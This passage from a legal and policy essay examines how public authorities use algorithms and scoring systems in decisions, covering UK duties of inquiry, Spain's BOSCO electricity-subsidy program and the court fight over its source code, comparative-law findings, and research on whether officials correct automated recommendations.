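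*Balajigari* (2019) is more helpful to applicants. The Home Office had refused settlement to migrants who had declared different earnings to it than to the tax authority. The Court of Appeal repeated that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. Officials who decide on hardship or residence therefore need to find out more than those who apply a fixed rule.

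Huq argues that the *Tameside* duty covers AI recommendations too. Where a system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the facts of the case and whether the system is reliable and suited to the task. How far it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Huq published this as a proposal in December 2026, but some practitioners already reason similarly. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies *Tameside* to councils that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the data behind their decisions.

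Extending *Tameside* to scores seems right, because a score is information like any other. An official who does not know what it measures cannot tell whether it helps to answer her question. It would be strange if *Tameside* required a minister to find out what striking teachers could prevent but let an official rely on a number that nobody in her office could explain.

### The software that the police did not check

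A court has already faulted a public authority for failing to examine its software, although under a different duty. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with those on a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people, and scored the similarity. If the score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures. The police approached someone only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on the match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued the police, saying the cameras had filmed him twice.

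In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges, who had lost in the first court. It found that the legal framework did not provide a proper basis for the interference with privacy and that the police had assessed the data protection risks inadequately. The police had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns how an authority makes policy. The authority cannot delegate it and must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know.

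The human check had impressed the first court, which called it a failsafe. The Court of Appeal did not think the check was enough. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and the check had no bearing on the complaint that the police had never found out whether the software was biased.

An officer had looked at 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and reported no bias. About 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones concerned people he classed as white north European. The court replied that these were the wrong figures, because nobody knew who had passed the cameras without causing an alert. About three of the false alerts concerned people from other groups, which could mean that the software favoured those groups or disadvantaged them, depending on how many of their members had passed. If, hypothetically, 100,000 people had passed and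 10,000 of them were from those groups, the false alert rate would be 0.03 per cent for those groups and 0.23 per cent for everyone else. If only 500 were from those groups, the rates would be 0.6 and 0.21 per cent, and the software would be nearly three times as likely to flag them wrongly.

The manufacturer said that it had trained the software on a representative mix of faces but would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court found this understandable but no excuse for the police, who had never satisfied themselves, directly or through an independent test, that the program was free of unacceptable bias. It did not matter that nobody had shown the software to be biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm, and welcome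 the court's guidance.

*Bridges* supports Huq's argument only by analogy, because the equality duty is statutory and limited to discrimination. If a score is equally unreliable for everyone, only a more general duty, such as the one in *Tameside*, would require the authority to discover this. Still, *Bridges* rules out the defence that a human check makes it unnecessary to examine the system.

### How closely courts should look

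Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, would go further than Huq. Huq reports that Craig would require authorities to inquire further when AI plays a large part in a decision, and that he doubts the usual test is sufficient. Under that test, known as *Wednesbury* after a 1947 case and applied in *Plantagenet Alliance*, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had enough information. Craig suggests that courts examine decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests.

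Huq replies that the existing test can achieve this. The information an authority needs for a rational decision depends on the circumstances. If it relies heavily on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability becomes central, and deciding without it may be irrational. The authority then has to inquire further, even though the threshold judges apply has not changed.

Huq's solution is practical because judges could adopt it without changing the law. It works well where an authority has made no inquiries. It is less secure where the authority made some inquiries but stopped too early, for instance after reading the supplier's brochure. Under *Wednesbury*, the authority can argue that other reasonable authorities would have stopped there too, which may be true as long as authorities commonly rely on brochures when buying software. Craig's approach would let a court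 decide for itself whether the inquiry was adequate, which seems safer for decisions about people's homes or income.

### A refusal for Samir

In an invented case, a council has the power to make emergency payments to households in serious hardship. Samir has multiple sclerosis and works as a freelance translator in weeks when he is well enough. He is behind with his rent and asks for £600. A machine-learning model gives his application a risk score of 81 out of 100 and recommends refusal, as it does for every score above 70. An official named Helen signs the refusal after seeing the score, the application and a bank statement showing that Samir received £1,400 three weeks ago.

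Helen should first have asked what the statute requires her to decide, which is whether Samir is in serious hardship. The model estimates how closely his application resembles earlier ones that investigators found to be false. A close resemblance may be a reason to check his figures, but it does not show whether he can pay his rent. She should then have asked about the £1,400. It may be his pay for three months' work, already spent on older arrears. Samir could have told her in a short phone call, and the duty to hear him was another reason to ask him.

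She also needed to know what a score of 81 means. It does not mean that the application is 81 per cent likely to be false. Suppose the council had tried the model on 1,000 applications, and investigators had then checked them all by hand and found 50 to be false. The model had recommended 100 refusals, as follows.

| Recommended refusals | False applications | Honest applications | Share that were false |
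|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a long-term illness | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| Other applicants | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| All | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise 93 per cent accuracy, because the model was right about 40 false applications and 890 honest ones. Yet most of the refusals it recommended were wrong, including nine out of ten of those for applicants with a long-term illness. Some of these applicants work when their health allows, and the model may be misclassifying their irregular earnings as hidden income. If Helen had known these error rates, she would have given the recommendation very little weight.

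The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag suspicious claims for benefit advances. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, reports that the department's own analyses found statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and whether the claimant was in a couple.

Helen cannot run such a trial in the time between two applications, so the council has to run it before she starts using the model and give her the results in a form she can use. Sales lists matters that courts should expect the human decision-maker to have considered, which also make a reasonable checklist for the council. They include whether each input has a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use rather than in the supplier's tests, which important factors the system leaves out, and how sure anyone can be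 that the inputs cause the outcome rather than merely accompany it. *Bridges* adds the comparison between groups. If the supplier will not allow the necessary tests, the council should buy a different system.

The council might also want the screen to warn Helen when a prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares hiding uncertain predictions from the official with showing them with a yellow flag. It measures the uncertainty of a predicted probability *p* as −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is 50 per cent, about 0.81 when *p* is 25 or 75 per cent, and 0 when *p* is 0 or 100 per cent. Uncertain predictions tend to be more common for groups that are scarce in the data, so hiding them would send more people from those groups down a separate track, with more delay and less consistent decisions. Sargeant and colleagues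 consider this legally riskier than a flag, but they leave open whether flags improve decisions. A flag would not have saved Samir if the model's predictions for people with his illness were wrong but had low uncertainty.

Whether a court would set the refusal aside depends on what Helen did. If she signed within seconds, nobody was meaningfully involved. The council then owed Samir the four safeguards, and if the model used his health data, the council also needed one of the special grounds. He could also argue that Helen had let the software dictate her decision. If she instead phoned him and learned that he had £5,000 in savings, the score hardly mattered, and the refusal would probably stand.

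The difficult case is the one in which Helen read everything, remained undecided and let the score decide. She was meaningfully involved, so Samir has no right to the safeguards. Under Huq's version of *Tameside*, he could argue that the council did not know how often the recommended refusals were wrong. If the council had relied on the advertised 93 per cent, it would reply that a reasonable authority could do the same. Samir should win, because that figure does not show how often recommended refusals were wrong, which is all that mattered to him, but under *Wednesbury* he might not. If the council had never compared error rates between ill and healthy applicants, he would have a firmer argument under *Bridges*.

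Samir might win and still not get the money. Bridges obtained only a declaration, and a court that annuls a refusal usually sends the case back to the authority, which can refuse again after a proper inquiry. Samir would first have to learn that a score existed. In court, the council's duty of candour would require it to explain the relevant facts fully, but few people sue over £600. Sales expects challenges to such systems to need expert witnesses, possibly with cross-examination, which is slow and costly. The law firm Sharpe Pritchard quotes the Law Commission, the official law reform body, as saying that judicial review is not well suited to scrutinising automated decisions. When the sums are small, only the council's own staff are likely to ask how often the model is wrong.

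## Spain's electricity subsidy software and the duties of good administration

In Spain, a program called BOSCO determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a non-governmental foundation that monitors public institutions, asked whether the program was making mistakes and fought for seven years before a court gave it the right to read the code. BOSCO applies fixed legal conditions to data from public registers. It doesn't make predictions or assign risk scores, so it shows what good administration requires of even simple software.

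### A green flag or a red one

The *bono social* discount helps vulnerable households pay for electricity. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment in Civio's case, describes two main ways to qualify. Some households qualify because their income is below a limit, which is higher for some applicants, such as people with disabilities, single parents and victims of gender violence. Others belong to a group that qualifies whatever its income, such as large families or pensioners on the minimum retirement or permanent-incapacity pension. The judgment puts the discount at 35 per cent, or 50 per cent for households with especially low incomes. Until 31 December 2026 the rates are 42.5 and 57.5 per cent, according to Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026).

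Applicants deal with an electricity company rather than the energy ministry. The company has five working days to enter their details in BOSCO, a program the ministry introduced in November 2017. Within another five working days, BOSCO reports that the applicant meets the requirements, that the applicant does not meet them, or that it could not carry out the check. The court called the first two results a green flag and a red flag. The company must follow the flag and tell the applicant the result. It learns little else, because a power company should not know, for example, that a customer is a victim of violence. But a red flag comes without reasons, and applicants had no other way to learn them.

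Civio reported that BOSCO had denied widows the discount and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require.

An invented case shows how such an error can arise. Carmen lives alone on a widow's pension of €9,800 a year. Suppose the income limit for one person is €12,000. She qualifies on income, although not through the pensioners' route, which requires a retirement or incapacity pension. Now suppose the program first checks whether the applicant is a pensioner, then whether she has one of those two pensions, and refuses her if she doesn't. Each condition in the code matches the decree, but the program refuses Carmen when it should go on to the income test.

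### Seven years for the source code

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results and its source code. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code, which the council considered intellectual property. Civio received one document that explained the program's functions and another that listed types of applicant and how the program should respond to each.

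A court of first instance rejected Civio's claim to the code in December 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, rejected its appeal in April 2024. Both relied on a government report which warned that attackers could use the code to find unknown weaknesses and reach tax and social security data. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the report even warned that attackers might mine cryptocurrency. Both courts also thought the code mattered little for legality, because BOSCO was a tool within a procedure and a judge could always compare the resulting decision with the law.

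That argument has some force. Carmen could take her pension certificate and tax return to court and win without reading the code. But she would first have to guess which condition she had supposedly failed, and winning would not help any other widow.

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It agreed with the government that BOSCO is a copyrighted program and not a regulation or an administrative act. But Spanish transparency law allows an authority to withhold information only after weighing the harm against the public interest in disclosure, and the lower courts had not weighed them properly. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and protect their investment, which matters less when the state writes a program for its own public task. The court also accepted that disclosure carries a security risk, but this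 is true of every program, so treating the risk as decisive would mean that nobody could ever obtain any code. Spain had published the code of its COVID contact-tracing app.

Other considerations favored disclosing the code. BOSCO's decisions affect a social right of people who are short of money, they come without reasons, and any error in the program recurs in every similar case. No independent body supervised such programs. The court concluded that the ministry's description of BOSCO's functions was not enough, because only the code shows exactly whether the program follows the law.

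Carmen's case supports this, since a description could list both routes correctly while the code never reached the second. But Civio had reported errors without having the code. An authority could also let outsiders test the program with invented applicants. This would catch mistakes in the situations they thought to try, so reading the code is most useful for situations that nobody tested.

The court held that automated decisions must be transparent and that this may "on occasion" require access to the code, a more cautious position than the claim in Civio (2025) that the ruling now applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. A commercial supplier's copyright would weigh more heavily against access than the state's. The court also mentioned precautions such as a duty of confidentiality, which might prevent an organisation that finds an error from publishing the lines of code that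 prove it. The judgment did not annul any refusal of the subsidy. It gave Civio only a right to see the code, whereas in Italy an unknowable algorithm can invalidate the decision itself. Civio reported in its review of the year that it had still not received the code by the end of 2025.

### Which body answers for the program

Spain has a statutory rule on who is responsible for automated decisions, but it does not fit BOSCO well. Article 41(1) of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as any act that an authority performs entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without a public employee taking a direct part. Article 41(2) requires the authority to designate beforehand the body or bodies in charge of specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision, quality control and, where appropriate, auditing the system and its source code. The authority must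 also indicate which body counts as responsible if someone challenges the act.

Article 41 goes further than an Australian-style deeming provision, which only attributes the output to an agency. Someone in Carmen's position should be able to learn whom to challenge and which office was responsible for checking the program. But Article 41 requires bodies to be named, whereas Finland records the people who wrote and tested the rules. One directorate can hold all the roles and supervise itself. The article also sets no standard for supervision, so a quality-control unit could comply without ever testing the program on a widow's application.

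In the litigation, the government called BOSCO merely auxiliary, and the first court held that an administrative body issued the decision. It is hard to say when that body would have done so, because a company employee types in the data, the program returns a flag, and the company writes to the customer. The Tribunal Supremo treated BOSCO as automated action by the administration, and noted that the Spanish data protection authority had classed it as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR in 2024. If BOSCO is automated administrative action, the ministry needs a designated body for challenges. The decree instead sends dissatisfied applicants to the consumer protection services, which do not run the program. The court did not have to decide where challenges should go, since Civio's case concerned access to the code.

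### Duties that reach back into the design

The court also relied on good administration, which it derived from the Spanish Constitution and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. This includes the right to be heard before an adverse measure is taken, to see their own file and to be given reasons for the decision.

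The Charter article, as worded, binds only the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits, that people cannot invoke it against a national authority. But in *H.N.*, an Irish asylum case of the same year, the court held that good administration is also a general principle of EU law, which national authorities must respect when they implement EU law. EU electricity legislation obliges member states to protect vulnerable customers, so the principle arguably covers BOSCO. It would not cover a benefit with no link to EU law, and people claiming one would have to rely on their own country's rules.

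Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, argue that these provisions bind the design of software even though none of them mentions it. An authority has to adapt the programming to the principles of good administration, whether its own staff write the system or a company supplies it. Programmers make so many choices before any case arrives that a duty that applied only to the final letter would come too late to affect them.

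Enforcement is difficult because courts usually hear from people after a refusal, and nobody can sue over a badly planned database that has not yet harmed anyone. The argument is more useful after a refusal. The ministry could not excuse itself by telling Carmen that BOSCO was not built to produce reasons, because that would be admitting a breach.

### Care and a hearing

The duty of care requires an authority to examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. The Court of Justice used this formula in 1991, in a dispute over whether a Munich university had to pay customs duty on an electron microscope. When an authority uses a program, someone must first check that each register records the facts the statute requires and is recent enough, and establish what an empty field means. The program must never treat a missing record as proof that an applicant has no entitlement.

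BOSCO distinguishes a red flag from a failed check. The first court found this reassuring, saying that applicants then supply documents and get a decision based on those. But the ministerial order that the Tribunal Supremo quotes requires the company to reject the application in such a case and pass on the program's explanation. Under a duty of care, as under the British duty to inquire, missing data should prompt a question to the applicant or another office. The duty also covers testing. The ministry's test document matched types of applicant with expected results, and such a test finds errors only for the types listed.

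A hearing would have given Carmen the chance to correct the program's mistake. The company must tell applicants if their forms are incomplete, but it does so before BOSCO consults the registers. The order does not provide for a pause between the red flag and the refusal. A better design would delay an intended refusal, show the applicant the data behind it and give her perhaps ten days to reply in her own words. An official would have to read the reply, because the program cannot be relied on to detect its own mistake. Awards could still go out immediately, as in the proposal for Rosa's migration office.

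### Reasons that an applicant can use

The court noted that the duty to give reasons in Spain's administrative procedure act covers automated acts too. A refusal that follows BOSCO's output would read more or less like this:

> You do not meet the requirements to be considered a vulnerable consumer.

The sentence repeats the result in legal language. Carmen cannot tell whether the problem is her income, her pension, her address or a typing error by the company. Adequate reasons for the same refusal would be only slightly longer:

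> We refused the discount because the social security register shows that you receive a widow's pension. The decree grants the discount regardless of income only to pensioners on the minimum retirement or permanent-incapacity pension. We did not compare your income of €9,800 with the limit of €12,000 for a person living alone.

The second letter gives the facts, their source and the rule, and anyone who helps Carmen with her post could see from the last sentence what went wrong. The letter doesn't make the refusal lawful, but an official who drafted it would probably notice the mistake before sending it. A rule-based program can produce such reasons fairly easily if it records each test it performs and each test it skips. To protect her privacy, the ministry could send the letter to Carmen directly and give the company only the flag.

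Publishing the source code would not achieve this. The Court of Justice explained why in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, but the agency cited trade secrecy.

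The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Carmen could be told, for example, "With a minimum retirement pension, you would have received the discount." She would then immediately ask why a widow with the same income should not receive it.

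The court held that a company need not reveal a protected trade secret to the customer straight away, but must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. Seven months later, the Tribunal Supremo weighed the state's copyright in BOSCO in a similar way. The two rulings help different people, since Civio needs the code to check the program for everybody, while Carmen needs one clear paragraph about herself.

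Although the ruling concerned a private company, the GDPR also binds public authorities. The right applies only if the decision is automated, but Carmen could use it, given the data protection authority's view of BOSCO.

### File, impartiality and review

Access to the file gives a person the evidence behind her own case. In a paper procedure, that evidence was letters and notes. For BOSCO, it should include the income figure and pension type that the program retrieved, the date of the query, the version of the rules in force and the result of each test. The program has to save these records when it decides, because registers change. If the social security office corrected Carmen's record in June, a printout from July would not show why BOSCO refused her in May. The source code is not part of her file in this sense. Civio obtained its right to the code under the transparency act, which lets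 anyone request public information without giving a reason.

BOSCO, the ministry's program, supports impartiality by removing a conflict of interest. Companies in the electricity sector bear the cost of the discount, so a company that assessed applications itself would have an interest in refusing them. But impartiality also requires that a procedure not burden one group without a reason. If Civio's report is right, the extra consent for large families was such a burden. With a learned model, the authority must look for such effects in the training data as well as the code, because the code will contain no explicit rule about large families.

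Whoever reviews a decision must be able to depart from the program's result and know what to look for. The government argued that a dissatisfied applicant should prove that she meets the statutory conditions, not that the program malfunctioned. That rule is sensible for the outcome of one case, but it works badly when the applicant has been given no reasons she can respond to. The Tribunal Supremo observed that BOSCO's opacity could also make complaints to the consumer services less effective. Running the program again would not help Carmen, just as it would not have helped Maria. She needs someone to compare her papers with the decree and report the discrepancy to whoever maintains the code.

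### The same cases in eleven legal systems

A comparative project published in 2026 offers evidence on how courts elsewhere would enforce these duties. Its researchers gave the same invented cases to legal experts for eleven jurisdictions: Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the EU itself, the United Kingdom, China and the United States. The experts predicted the outcomes under their own law. This method keeps researchers from assuming that a right with the same name leads to the same result everywhere, a common mistake in comparative law.

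One case was based on a real dispute in Amsterdam. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, recounts that the Dutch expert described it at a meeting in Rome in 2024, and the group turned it into a question. A restaurant owner applies for COVID aid on a platform, and a page tells her that she is ineligible without giving reasons or letting her correct her entries. Nearly all the experts thought that she would have a right to reasons. In the Amsterdam dispute, the authority had at first denied that such a page was a decision, but the district court disagreed. The Australian tax office had similarly denied that its letter to Pintarich was a decision.

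De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares the answers to two harsher cases. In the first, a data-mining program sends a taxpayer a demand for more tax for 2022 and a penalty for fraud. The demand gives no reason except that the program was used, although the taxpayer's income and tax payments were the same as in 2021.

The taxpayer could challenge the demand in every jurisdiction, but on different grounds. The main defect would be the lack of reasons in Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the EU, and the lack of evidence in Germany and Estonia. An authority that loses for lack of reasons may write better ones and send the same bill again, and Dutch procedure expressly gives it opportunities to repair its reasoning. If it loses for lack of evidence, it has to find evidence to support the bill. The taxpayer would do best where the court can also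 settle the correct amount, as in Germany, France and Austria.

In the second case, a fraud algorithm flags a woman who receives unemployment benefit. Most of the people it flags are not citizens. The woman must prove that she is unemployed or repay the money with a penalty. The protection is much weaker than in the first case. If she had no proof, a German court would uphold the repayment without considering discrimination, and she would face a similar obstacle in American courts and before the Court of Justice.

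A court that looks only at one person's papers will miss whether the algorithm flags non-citizens more often than citizens. To see that, it needs figures for both groups. Suppose 100 citizens and 100 non-citizens have all lost the documents they need, and the algorithm flags 10 of the citizens and 50 of the non-citizens. Each demand for repayment may be correct by itself, but non-citizens have to repay five times as often.

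Such figures may be easier to get than the code. According to De Bellis, Austrian and Dutch authorities would probably have to release statistics on the nationality of the people flagged, but could keep the system's workings secret. French law makes public source code open in principle, but makes an exception for the detection of offences. In the Dutch *SyRI* case of 2020, a court in The Hague did not order the state to disclose its risk model, but it declared the underlying legislation invalid because nobody could judge without that information whether the intrusion into private life was proportionate.

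Governments often defend this secrecy by saying that fraudsters would adapt to a published model. That argument is reasonable for a list of suspicious patterns but weak for BOSCO, because the rules for qualifying are already public in the decree. The Spanish ruling is therefore a stronger precedent for programs that determine entitlement than for fraud detection.

Many jurisdictions would also exclude organisations like Civio from the second case. An association for unemployed people would probably lack standing in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and China, though it might have standing in Italy or the Netherlands. In Spain, a transparency request avoids this problem because the person requesting the code need not be a party to a dispute.

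The project's answers are predictions by experts, and some of its generalisations are too broad. Conticelli writes that all the jurisdictions, with exceptions, consider a fully automatic procedure unlawful, but German and French statutes permit it under certain conditions. De Bellis treats the fraud algorithm as outside the AI Act's high-risk list because of an exception for detecting financial fraud. That exception is in the list's entry on credit scoring, and public benefits have a separate entry, so the stricter duties may well apply.

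### Inside four Danish systems

Predictions about courts are little help in understanding offices that nobody sues. Roehl and Crompvoets studied such offices directly. They chose four cases from policy areas that differed in how much people disagree about a policy's aims and about cause and effect within it, because they expected both kinds of disagreement to influence how authorities automate. This makes their results more informative than those from four random cases would be.

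| Policy area | Decisions a year | Disagreement about cause and effect | Share that software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness benefit | 40,000 | Low | 70–80% |
| Return to work after illness | 120,000 | High | None |
| Farm subsidies | 37,000 | Medium | 70–80% |
| Property valuation | 1,700,000 | Very high | 70–80% |

Property valuation is the area with the most disagreement about cause and effect, yet software alone would issue roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million of its decisions a year. This does not fit scholars' usual assumption that authorities should automate simple decisions and leave complex ones to people. The number of cases probably explains much of this. It may also matter that a valuation needs no conversation, whereas caseworkers who help people back to work talk to them often and have to judge what they can manage.

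Roehl and Crompvoets identified six points at which automation affected good administration. Only one, giving accurate and comprehensible reasons, appears in a typical list of procedural rights. The others are what people are led to expect, how an office combines legal and technical expertise, whether oversight works, whether someone keeps checking quality, and how the office copes with complexity. The findings support Galetta and Hofmann's view that an authority has to meet its duties long before it sends a letter. They also suggest that design alone is not enough, because several of the six points depend on how an office organises its staff once the system is running.

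The study cannot show how often the decisions were wrong, and the authorities were still introducing two of the four systems. Denmark's high level of trust in government may also have made people less inclined to complain.

### What speed and consistency are worth

Good administration includes a decision within a reasonable time, which is a strong argument for using software. If Carmen cannot pay her electricity bill, an answer in ten working days is more useful to her than a carefully reasoned one after six months. Software can also make decisions more consistent, an advantage Galetta and Hofmann associate with fixed rules in areas where many officials handle mass claims. They report that Norway automates most tax decisions for individuals and more than 70 per cent of applications to its student loan fund. They also note that learning systems may be somewhat less consistent because they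 adapt.

Consistency is valuable only if the rule is right. BOSCO would refuse every widow in Carmen's position if it had the fault imagined above. The Tribunal Supremo called this the multiplier effect of an automated error.

The same effect can help applicants once somebody finds the error. If a hundred officials had made the mistake by hand, an authority would have to reopen thousands of paper files to learn whom it had wronged. A ministry that had saved the data behind each red flag could correct the order of the tests, rerun the old applications and write to every widow it had refused, including those who never complained. If it had saved only the flags, it would have to ask them all to apply again.

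## Do officials correct the machine? Experiments and field data

Italy's rule of non-exclusivity, Britain's test of meaningful involvement and the oversight duties in the AI Act all rely on officials to recognise bad recommendations and change them. Researchers have tested whether people do this in job centres, police forces and laboratories, and most of the results are discouraging. In some offices, staff distrusted the software but followed it anyway.

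### Poland's job centres

From 2014, job centres in almost 350 Polish towns and cities used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, the program used 24 items of information. Eight came from registration, such as age, gender and disability. The rest came from an interview in which staff had to fit the person's answers into fixed categories, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. About two thirds of people received the second profile, on which job centres spent the most. Around 30 per cent received the third, for people with serious difficulties such as a disability or an addiction, and local centres had little to offer them.

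The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, and staff could reject it. Early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Yet in a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change.

Most staff lacked the time to consider a profile in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the software recorded each change and that staff were supposed to type in a justification, which made changing a profile slower than accepting it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

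*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish program in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on software. The study identifies four other kinds of influence on staff in Poland: policy, organisation, professionalism and the technology itself.

The program ended for a different reason. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the program could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

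### What an override rate can show

If a program makes 10,000 recommendations, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and officials change 0.6 per cent, there are 500 wrong recommendations and 60 changes. Even if every change corrects an error, 440 errors remain, so at this error rate officials who change so few recommendations cannot be protecting many people.

But the override rate means little without the error rate. The table shows possible results for 10,000 recommendations, assuming each case has only two outcomes, so overriding a correct recommendation makes the decision wrong.

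| Wrong recommendations | Changes by officials | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 440 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 600 | 450 | 150 | 200 |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |

Sixty changes are far too few if 500 recommendations are wrong, but nearly perfect if only 50 are. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since careful officials also leave a good program's results alone. A high rate doesn't prove care either. In the last row, officials change 5 per cent of recommendations, exactly the share that is wrong, but pick them at random. Their statistics would look healthy to an inspector, but the officials would nearly double the number of errors.

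The Polish figure may also understate how much judgment staff exercised. They entered the interview answers themselves, so someone who wanted a different profile for a client could have picked a different obstacle from the list of 22. The program would then have produced that profile without anyone recording a change. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer made the decision, while elsewhere the profile was one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted the result to what the unemployed person hoped for.

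Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask how independently officers judge, which seems right. An auditor trying to answer that would have to know how often VioGén was wrong and whether officers were right to change its recommendation in the other 5 per cent of cases.

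### Whether people defer to machines

Green (2022) describes the two forms of automation bias in a review of the research, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice despite contradictory evidence. Psychologists had documented both by the end of the 1990s, among experts as well as beginners. It was less clear whether officials and citizens show the same bias when they judge individual cases.

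*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the human expert, and another experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

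The comparison tests whether people are more likely to follow a machine than an expert, not whether they resist bad advice. If 60 per cent of participants had followed a wrong prediction whether it came from the machine or the expert, the researchers would have found no automation bias, even though most participants would have made a mistake.

In the experiment with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

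Selective adherence by reviewers can create inequality even when the program treats two groups alike. Suppose a program wrongly predicts failure for 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If reviewers correct 40 of the errors about majority teachers but only 20 of those about minority teachers, 60 majority teachers and 80 minority teachers are left with a wrong prediction.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again there was no sign of automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination by algorithm. If that explains the result, the effect may fade. Alternatively, civil servants may be more careful than the public. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the participants and the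 political climate changed at the same time.

Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' intuitive professional judgment and others contradicted it, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations they already agreed with, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers may well catch a foolish recommendation, but they would also reject a sound one that contradicted their prejudices, so a fair system could do little to correct them.

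A larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals counter discrimination by AI. The EDPS reports that it involved 1,400 professionals making human resources and lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and some without. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. The researchers found that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. If so, fair treatment of applicants depends largely on which system the employer bought, and the person overseeing it adds little protection.

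The Joint Research Centre also held interviews and workshops. Participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests openly. The study is weaker evidence about officials than about bank staff. But a benefits office has a budget and a backlog, even though it makes no profit, so its officials probably face similar pressure to serve the organisation.

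The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, where a technical fault caused the risk-scoring program to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence is more persuasive than a laboratory result because the staff were handling real cases. They could also check the score against the details of the call. An official who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less information for spotting an error.

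All these systems gave a score, a category or a short recommendation. A language model can also write several paragraphs of reasons, and experiments with explanations suggest that this could make its errors harder to catch. In a 2021 study that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. They chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. Green cites other experiments in which explanations raised people's trust in wrong advice, including explanations unrelated to how the program worked. A fluent refusal letter might have the same effect on a busy caseworker, but an authority would have to test this with its own staff and model, because choosing antidepressants is very different from deciding housing benefit claims.

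### The cost of disagreeing

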